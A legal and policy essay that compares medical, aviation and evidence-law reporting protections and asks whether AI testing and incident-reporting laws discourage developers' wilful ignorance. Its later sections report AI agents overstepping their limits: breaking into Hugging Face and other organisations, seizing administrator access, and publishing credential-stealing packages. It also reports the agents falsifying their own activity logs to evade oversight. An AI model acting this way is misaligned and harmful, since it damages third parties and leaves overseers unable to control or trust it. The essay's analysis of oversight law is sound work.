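US law keeps analyses of medical mistakes out of most court cases. Aviation reporting programs remove names from reports and waive some penalties, and product liability law stops juries from hearing about many repairs. These protections cover accidents and near-misses, which are closer to what AI developers find than the rule violations that environmental audits look for. They mainly address fear of civil suits or, in aviation, fear of the regulator, and they are weakest against prosecutors.

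### Peer review and patient safety organisations

In peer review, doctors judge whether a colleague treated a patient properly. Nearly every American state has a statute that keeps at least some of these reviews out of malpractice suits, for much the same reason Judge Corcoran gave in the Bredice case. But Mitchell (2023) explains in *Practical Considerations Arising from the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act* that the states disagreed about which documents to protect. The statutes also don't bind federal judges who hear federal claims. According to The Federal Lawyer (2013), an earlier federal law on peer review did not make the documents privileged, and some judges concluded that Congress had rejected such a privilege.

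In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals, and recommended legal protection for people who reported errors. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

The act protects "patient safety work product". To create it, a hospital works with a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects reports from many hospitals and advises them. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the act cover reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for the organisation and sends to it, the organisation's own work, and the hospital's internal deliberations about what to report.

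Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a drug and writes the dose in the patient's chart. The hospital interviews her, finds that two vials look alike, and sends its analysis to the patient safety organisation. The patient's lawyer can't get the analysis, but can get the chart and question the nurse under oath. The act doesn't protect medical records, bills or other original records, or anything the hospital collects separately from its safety reporting system. The hospital must still keep the records that other laws require.

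According to the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections*, the privilege covers criminal subpoenas as well as civil and administrative ones, unlike the Texas privilege for environmental audits.

Prosecutors can use patient safety work product only if a judge first reads it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a criminal act, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere (U.S. Code, 2015). Disclosure in a criminal case ends the material's confidentiality but apparently not its privilege, so an injured patient might read the analysis in a newspaper but be unable to use it in a malpractice suit.

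### The fights in Kentucky and Florida

Most of the litigation has concerned documents that serve two purposes. Luvetta Goff died after elective spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and a nurse wrote an incident report in the hospital's safety system. Goff's estate sued the surgeons and asked for the report. The leading opinion in the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) held that the act didn't protect the report, because state rules already required hospitals to keep incident reports, and storing a required report in a different system didn't make it secret.

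That opinion lacked majority support, and the court soon retreated from it. In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), the Kentucky Supreme Court rejected a trial judge's test that protected only documents the hospital created for the "sole purpose" of reporting to a patient safety organisation. A hospital could put information the state required into its safety system without losing the privilege, as long as it also gave that information to the state. If it didn't, a judge could read the file and separate out whatever the state's reports would normally contain. This gives hospitals a good reason to file their compulsory reports.

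Florida, by contrast, gives patients a constitutional right to see records of "adverse medical incidents" under Amendment 7, which voters approved in 2004. In the Charles case, a Jacksonville hospital handed over some documents about a patient's injury but withheld occurrence reports it had sent to a patient safety organisation. Florida's Supreme Court ordered it to produce them. According to Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), the court held that a hospital can't shield documents by choosing where to put them.

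Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, arguing that a state can't override Congress's definition of protected information. The Court declined to hear the case in October 2017, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*. An American Medical Association writer warned that such rulings can stifle the sharing of reports (Parks, in *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*). This prediction is plausible, but it comes from a group whose members are often defendants.

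Hospital lawyers have a stronger complaint about inconsistent rulings. Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville (2024), in *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All*, argue that courts misunderstand the act. As with the self-critical analysis privilege, nobody writing a report can be sure that a judge will protect it.

### Reports without names

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to *ASRS*, a NASA article on confidential reporting.

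The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Pilots didn't trust it, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. The agency therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the programme, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an account by the system's director, Reynard, calls NASA an "honest broker".

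A pilot who crosses a runway without permission can report it to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for the pilot's name. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the pilot to ask why it happened. They then delete the names of people, companies and aircraft, return the strip to the pilot as a receipt, and destroy the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so nobody can later get the pilot's name from its files.

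The FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action. It may still learn of the violation from somebody else, such as a controller. In that case it can find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
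- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she "became aware or should have been aware" of it.

Reynard thought the system could perhaps have worked without the waiver of penalties, but not without the ban on using reports. The wording of the deadline is also useful, because someone who discovers an old mistake still has 10 days to report it, while someone who ignored obvious signs does not.

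Accidents and crimes fall outside the system, so NASA forwards reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the names attached. Reynard explains that NASA's staff can't legally withhold such information. The FAA narrowed its original waiver in 1979 after a controversy, and Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system.

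The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. NASA has used the reports to send more than 8,150 safety alerts. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

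The contents of the reports are better evidence of candour than their number, because filing a report is an easy way to guard against a penalty. When the system had received about 297,000 reports, Reynard wrote that people admitted human errors in more than 70% of them. But NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample, so they can reveal a hazard but not how common it is.

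### Repairs after an accident

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. If a shop fits a handrail after a customer falls, the customer's lawyer can't argue that the handrail proves the stairs were unsafe. The rule also covers design changes, new warnings, new company policies and employee dismissals.

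The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first was that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since even a careful owner may improve the stairs after a customer carelessly trips on them. The committee gave more weight to the second, that people might not make repairs if juries would treat them as admissions of fault.

In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the California Supreme Court doubted that this applies to large manufacturers. The company had changed the metal in a vehicle's gearbox after an accident. The court called it "manifestly unrealistic" to think that a mass producer would leave a defect in place and risk countless further lawsuits, and it refused to apply California's version of the rule to strict liability. Congress and the federal courts later took the opposite view, and since 1997 the federal rule has expressly covered product defects.

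Which side is right depends on how many lawsuits are pending and how many more accidents are likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each lawsuit is worth $1 million, and that telling jurors about a repair raises the chance of losing from 40% to 60%. A landlord with one pending lawsuit over a loose stair would then lose an extra $200,000, on average, by fixing it. If there is a 10% chance of another fall, leaving the stair alone would cost only $40,000. A carmaker that expects 20 more accidents would lose $8 million by leaving a defect in place, so it should fix the car with or without the rule. But if it already faces 50 lawsuits over the defect, the rule matters again, because without it the repair would add $10 million to the carmaker's expected losses, more than the $8 million it would save.

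Nobody knows how often companies reason like this. Harvard's *The Exploding Pinto*, teaching materials on evidence, says that no data test the rule's central assumption and that most people may not know the rule exists. Carmakers' lawyers certainly know it, but a small shopkeeper, who is more likely to need it, probably doesn't.

Rule 407 protects a company's investigation of an accident much less than the repairs that follow. Lawyers at Goldberg Segalla (2021) collected rulings in which courts let plaintiffs use such investigations. Most courts don't count an investigation as a remedial measure because it doesn't itself make anything safer. Massachusetts is an exception, and a 1988 case there excluded the results of a transport authority's inquiry (Commonwealth of Massachusetts). Elsewhere, a company that replaces a part can keep evidence of the replacement from the jury, but not necessarily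 the report explaining why the old part failed. The rule therefore encourages repairs more than investigations.

The rule has other gaps. It governs what jurors hear, so a plaintiff can still demand documents about the repair. The plaintiff can also mention the repair at trial if the company claims that a safer design was impossible. And the rule covers only changes made after the plaintiff's injury. If an AI developer strengthened a safeguard in March because of a bad test result, and an older version of its model attacked a hospital in May, the hospital could use the March change as evidence against the developer.

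### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

The case of RaDonda Vaught shows what can happen to someone who reports a fatal mistake. In December 2017 Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was supposed to give the sedative Versed to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was nervous about a scan. Vaught couldn't find it in the electronic medicine cabinet, so she overrode a safeguard and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, instead. Murphey stopped breathing and later died.

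Vaught told hospital staff about the error as soon as she realised it. She later told state investigators that she had been distracted and complacent and should have checked the label. The hospital dismissed her, reached a settlement with Murphey's family and failed to report the error to regulators. The medical examiner, who hadn't heard about the drug, attributed the death to natural causes. The case became public only after an anonymous tip led to a federal inspection in 2018.

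Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. It acquitted her of reckless homicide, which requires awareness of the risk. Failing to notice the danger therefore made her crime less serious but didn't excuse her. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Prosecutors never charged the hospital.

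No reporting privilege would have helped her much. The privilege for patient safety work product protects documents, but prosecutors could rely on the inspection, hospital records and her own interview with investigators. Under aviation's rules, a report about a death would have gone to investigators with her name on it. Saying nothing might have been her best legal protection, since the official cause of death was already wrong.

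The American Nurses Association said after the verdict that criminalising honest mistakes would discourage people from reporting them. The American Hospital Association and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a charity that studies drug errors, also criticised the prosecution. In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from prosecution for harm caused by their care, except in cases of gross negligence or worse misconduct.

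Nobody seems to have shown that reporting fell after the verdict. The verdict's effect would be hard to measure, because the number of reports depends on how many errors happen as well as on how willing people are to admit them, and the pandemic changed both hospital staffing and the mix of patients. Some nurses told journalists they would be more reluctant to report, which is evidence of fear but doesn't establish how they behave when a patient is in danger and a colleague may have seen the mistake.

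### What injured people lose

| Design | Who holds the information | What it shields | From whom | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety work product | The hospital and its patient safety organisation | Reports and analyses prepared for that organisation | Patients' lawyers, regulators and, with an exception, prosecutors | Medical records, witnesses' knowledge and, in many courts, records the state requires |
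| Aviation reporting | NASA, without names | The reporter's identity and, often, his or her licence | The FAA's enforcement staff | Accidents, crimes and evidence from other sources |
| Rule 407 | The company | Repairs made after the injury | Jurors deciding who was at fault | The investigation, earlier changes and repairs used for other purposes |

Patients lose the most when safety records are kept out of court. A patient who was under anaesthetic can't say what went wrong, and the defendants may have written the chart. A nurse's account from the same day could be the best evidence. Without it, the family may have to pay an expert to reconstruct events, or may find no lawyer willing to take the case.

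Supporters of the privilege reply, as the Supreme Court did in Upjohn, that the account wouldn't exist without it. That can't be true of an incident report the hospital had to write anyway. Florida's voters evidently thought patients were losing too much because of the privilege.

Aviation's protections disadvantage injured people less, because the ASRS excludes accidents and most of its reports describe events in which nobody was hurt. But somebody injured later can't use the files to prove that a particular airline had received warnings. Under Rule 407, the plaintiff loses evidence of a later safety fix, which is often weak evidence, and can usually still use the documents that explain the fix.

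### What an AI incident system could copy

The most useful feature of the aviation system is that neither the regulator nor the reporter's employer runs it. Airlines also have their own reporting programmes, but NASA warns in its article that a company may suppress findings that make it look bad, and that other companies can't learn from findings it doesn't share. NASA bars ASRS analysts from working for the FAA or the airlines. An AI version would need experts who don't work for a developer, and these may be hard to find.

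AI law could sensibly divide evidence the way medicine does. An agent's raw logs resemble a patient's chart, so a hospital harmed by the agent should be able to get them. The developer's discussion of why its safeguards failed resembles the analysis a hospital sends to a patient safety organisation, and could stay out of civil suits. Following Clouse, the developer could lose that protection if it failed to file the incident reports that AI laws require. The 2005 act also forbids hospitals to retaliate against employees who report in good faith, and AI engineers might value a similar rule more than protection from a regulator.

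Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a runway, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a description of a model's behaviour may reveal which company made it. A ban on using the report as evidence would therefore matter more than anonymity. Developers might also worry about how customers and rivals would react, which such a ban wouldn't prevent.

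The hardest choice would be which reports to exclude from protection. If a reporting system for AI copied the aviation rules, a developer could safely report that its model had tried to leave a test environment and failed. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as an accident or a crime, and the report would go to investigators with the company's name on it. If legislators also made it an offence to release a model while knowing that it can hack, even a report about a model that had harmed nobody could be evidence of a crime. The system would then exclude some of the most important reports, unless the law also barred prosecutors from using them.

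## Do laws that require AI testing and record-keeping cure ignorance?

Laws that require testing and record-keeping can cure ignorance if they also set a standard for the tests. The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them with up-to-date methods. American state laws mostly require a developer to publish and follow its own safety plan, so a developer that would rather not know about a danger can leave tests for it out of the plan.

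The aviation and hospital programmes encourage people to share what they already know, whereas a law can require a company to find out about dangers. If a developer has a legal duty to test its model for hacking and skips the test, it has broken the law whether or not the model can hack, and it can't defend itself by saying it didn't know. The Bank of New England was in this position when it failed to file reports, as was PG&E when it failed to combine its pipeline data.

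Those were crimes, whereas the AI laws in force in Europe and the American states punish developers with civil or administrative fines. Skipping a required test could still matter in a criminal trial, because prosecutors could present it as a deliberate step to avoid learning about a danger.

### The case for compulsory records, and a reply

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes 15 duties and policies, most of which concern documentation, to counter companies' incentive to suppress written evidence of danger when no law requires them to document it. Developers would register their models, assess the risks, describe their security and shutdown procedures, and report incidents. Courts could compare developers' records, and a developer with unusually thin records would look careless. The paper also argues that uncertainty about AI's dangers may justify delaying limits on what developers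 can build, but is a reason to require documentation now.

The paper's evidence that companies suppress records consists mainly of legal advice and the Ford Pinto verdict, both of which concerned civil liability. General Motors' training slides are further evidence, but they also suggest that engineers who have to keep records may learn to write bland ones.

Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory disclosure can reduce testing. This is a more serious objection, but it applies only to laws that require disclosure and leave testing optional. A law that requires both avoids the problem, as long as regulators can tell whether a company has really tested. It therefore matters whether each AI law requires tests, records or disclosure, or only requires a company to follow its own plan.

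### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the strongest testing duty. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Another article requires them to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request.

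These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for negligence, so having no bad results on file does not protect one that carelessly failed to test.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law research institute LawAI, reports that the code expects test results for a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried hard to bring out everything it can do. This directly discourages half-hearted tests. OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused in 2025. The act still binds Meta, though regulators would have to argue with it about what the state of the art requires.

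California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves much more to the developer. *California § 22757.12* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework. According to a legislative analysis of a late version before the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. Read literally, that would let a developer comply by admitting that it doesn't test for some danger, although the admission would invite public criticism.

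A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. SB 53 has no general rule that a developer must keep its test logs, but a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years.

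The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Whoever was right, other developers can see from the accusation that a specific promise is riskier than a vague one.

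New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The final act requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits are due to start in 2028.

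| Law | Must developers test? | Must they keep test records? | Must they disclose? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, to the state of the art | Yes | To regulators | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Only as their own plan provides | Only in narrow cases | Plan, summaries and critical incidents | In force, changes under discussion |
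| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Plan and critical incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California, with outside audits | Enough to satisfy an auditor | Plan and critical incidents | Passed, audits from 2028 |

The size of the fines matters too. In the worked example, honest testing cost the developer $10 million, so if nothing else penalises ignorance, a duty to test works only if the expected fine for skipping the test is more than $10 million. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion faces a maximum EU fine of $600 million, so even a 2% chance of paying it would be enough. In California, a $1 million fine wouldn't be enough even if the developer were certain to pay it, unless the state counted many violations. A developer may still comply to protect its reputation, or because a violation would help people who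 sue it.

### Federal proposals to override the states

Congress could replace the state laws before anyone learns how well they work. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models for three years. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, disclose the results of their risk assessments and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These daily fines would make skipping a promised test much more expensive than California's fines do.

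The two sponsors introduced the main oversight provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Like the criminal bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require testing for serious risks and regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. After critics objected, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise that part to give states a clearer role, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why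 Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

A federal law that overrode state AI laws might reduce ignorance overall if it required serious testing, because Illinois and New York don't require it now. If the federal law required only published plans, it would stop states from trying anything stronger.

### Who decides whether a test is good enough?

Suppose a developer can satisfy a testing duty with either an honest test that costs $10 million or a superficial one that costs $1 million and never finds anything. The duty achieves nothing unless regulators can recognise a superficial test and impose an expected fine of more than $9 million for it. The superficial test also gives the developer a reassuring report to show a jury.

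Japan's nuclear industry had a similar problem before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. Kierans and colleagues still want AI developers to document more, partly because research with judges, lawyers and insurers suggested that good records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability. That counters the incentive to suppress records, but a company benefits only if its records show it behaving well.

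An early version of California's SB 1047 gave developers a more direct reason to conclude that their models lacked hazardous capabilities. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, explains that a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had certain capabilities of this kind. The exemption freed it from the bill's main duties, such as building a way to shut the model down and writing a safety protocol. A developer that was wrong but had acted reasonably and in good faith would not have violated the law.

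A court might have decided that nobody can reasonably exclude a danger without testing for it. Even then, a developer would still have had a reason to stop testing once it had enough evidence to claim the exemption, because more tests could only have taken the exemption away. Weil proposed making developers pay for harm whether or not anyone could have foreseen the danger. Legislators removed the exemption before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

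SB 53 contains a milder version of the same problem. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that has run few tests can more easily make a reassuring statement in good faith. LawAI also points out that the summaries of internal risks cover only the assessments a developer chooses to conduct, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue more generally that companies gain by skipping an assessment or doing it badly if a reporting duty depends on that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. Requiring regular reports whether or not a developer has assessed anything would reduce this incentive.

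Auditors could help, depending on what they check. Under the June federal draft, they would check whether a developer had followed its own safety plan, so they might have no grounds to object to a weak plan. They would have full access to the company's records and staff, which would at least make a hidden result easier to find. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as payment didn't depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. An evaluator who wants to be hired again might still avoid upsetting a client. In September 2026 California passed a law on certifying AI auditors that includes independence standards, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

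### Did OpenAI have to report the July incident?

Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI arguably had no duty under state law to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth category, for deceptive models, could apply.

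That category requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation later found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to establish. It remains doubtful whether the condition about catastrophic risk is met, because the damage was limited and most improvements in AI make models more capable of causing harm.

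Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until it has investigated, even though reports are meant to prompt investigations. The definition therefore helps a developer that doesn't investigate, because one that never checks whether its model faked the logs may honestly conclude that it has nothing to report. Even a compulsory report requires little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description.

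Compute thresholds can also make it unclear whether a law applies. SB 53 covers incidents involving a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to LawAI, public information doesn't show whether the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the break-in exceeded that threshold.

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI shows that its duty to report under EU law was also uncertain. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release one of the models involved. The duty to report probably arose because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, was also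 involved.

This report isn't strong evidence that the European duty makes companies disclose what they would otherwise keep secret. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI didn't tell the AI Office about an earlier incident in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. Legal uncertainty may explain why OpenAI didn't report the incident, but a developer that wants to disclose less can also exploit that uncertainty.

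California may narrow the gap. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents, outside evaluators, and independent checks on developers' safety frameworks (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). OpenAI had asked in August for a legal duty to monitor models during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but SB 53 hasn't changed yet.

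LawAI recommends requiring developers to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm. Developers have less room to dispute whether such events happened. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, specifically to discourage willful blindness, and to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Its proposed duty to report near misses and anything else the developer considers important to public safety is weaker, because a developer that investigates less will consider fewer things important.

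The number of unreported incidents could be large. California's attorney general alleged in a civil suit filed on 16 November that OpenAI's agents had been involved in at least 80 other cyber incidents (Grande 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). The court hasn't tested that allegation, and some of the incidents may have been trivial.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies can invoke it. Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, is using it to challenge AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, and by July 2026 the case was before a federal appeals court, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

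The result may depend on how strictly the court examines the law. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The trial judge applied an intermediate test that required the state to have a valid interest in the information. California prefers a lenient test for factual disclosures and says consumers need the information to choose products. A broad ruling for SpaceXAI could endanger the disclosure rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A lawyer for a group that supports California thinks the courts will probably side with the state, but warns that repeated requests to suspend such laws could delay them.

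In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, because the state was making companies express opinions about speech. A required hacking test seems easier to defend, since whether a model breaks into a test system is a matter of fact. A duty to publish an opinion on whether a model poses "catastrophic risk" is more vulnerable to the same objection.

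Legislators could lower the risk by separating the duty to test from the duty to report. Requiring a company to run a test regulates what it does, much like requiring a factory to inspect its boilers. If the company reports the results confidentially to a regulator, the state isn't forcing it to address the public. But possible victims would learn less under this arrangement, as they do under an audit privilege.

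### Self-incrimination

Executives, unlike companies, can invoke the Fifth Amendment. Suppose one law requires a chief executive to certify the results of a hacking test, and another makes it a crime to release a model while knowing it can hack. If the model hacked successfully in the test and she plans to release it without safeguards, an honest certificate could help convict her.

The Supreme Court has allowed some compulsory reports that might incriminate the person making them. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law requiring drivers involved in accidents to stop and give their names, because the law applied to the public at large and served mainly to regulate traffic. But in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), it held that a gambler could refuse to register for a gambling tax, because the requirement was aimed at people who were very likely to be breaking other laws. A duty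 on every large developer to certify its tests looks more like the traffic law, while a duty only on developers whose models had failed a test would look more like the gambling tax.

A company can also have someone other than the chief executive sign the certificate. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court reasoned that a company must answer the government's questions through someone who can do so without incriminating himself. The government would still receive reports, but a developer might choose a signatory who knew very little, and the certificate would then not show what the chief executive knew. Legislators could instead bar prosecutors from using a certificate against the person who signed it. The chief executive would then have less reason to avoid seeing the test results, but prosecutors would need other evidence to convict her if she released the model anyway.

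## Would frontier AI developers stop testing for dangerous capabilities?

Frontier AI developers probably would not stop testing for dangerous capabilities, at least when the danger is hacking. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched for similar incidents and gave outside evaluators more access. But OpenAI told the public less than it knew, and the lawsuits that followed give developers some reason to run narrower tests. Almost all the legal pressure came from civil suits and regulators, so there is little evidence of how developers behave under threat of prosecution.

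### Why developers test

Developers' own safety policies call for stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous capabilities, so a company has to test a model for them before deciding how to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its policy, and began releasing it the same week. If it were a crime to release a model while knowing that it can hack, the announcement would be very strong evidence that OpenAI knew. No such crime existed, so the announcement carried less legal risk than it would under some of the bills now before Congress.

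Customers want evidence too. Large American banks have been blocking other companies' AI agents from making transactions in customers' accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). A developer that wants the banks' business has to show that its agents stay within their instructions. The effect of investors is less clear. AI companies may soon sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and American securities law requires them to warn buyers about serious risks. That is a reason to study the risks early, but an executive might prefer not to discover a new one shortly before the sale.

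Testing also protects the developer's own systems. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental agents compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If that is true, a developer that doesn't study its agents may be among the first they harm.

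Staff also put pressure on companies. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies are afraid their employees will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. Wiblin wants more of this pressure and may overrate it, but a few hundred researchers with other job offers have unusual bargaining power. Finally, European law requires developers of the most capable models to test them.

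These reasons apply more to some dangers than to others. Hacking ability is useful to paying customers, and it threatens the developer's own network. Few customers will pay for a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, and that ability doesn't endanger the developer more than anyone else. Developers' willingness to test for hacking is therefore weak evidence that they would keep testing for other dangerous capabilities.

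### How the 2026 incidents came out

| Incident | Who first said the developer's AI was responsible | Time since the incident | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to the internet during a test, October 2025 | OpenAI | 11 months | A new disclosure policy |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, from May 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters | Up to 4 months | The researchers' own search |
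| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, May 2026 | Outside researchers | Months | The researchers' investigation |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8 days | Hugging Face had reported the attack |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to 4 months | A review after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI agents interact with US government websites | OpenAI | Unclear | A wider review of its models' activity |

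Meta disclosed a similar incident in August 2026. According to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened.

OpenAI's fastest disclosure came after a victim had already gone public. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. California alleges that OpenAI had "ignored or missed" earlier signs. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them could decide a criminal case, but California's claims are civil, so the state hasn't had to choose between the two.

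Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence against the theory of defensive ignorance. Nobody had publicly accused the company of anything when it reviewed its old test runs and announced the three intrusions. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and other people were also looking for stray agents after the Hugging Face attack.

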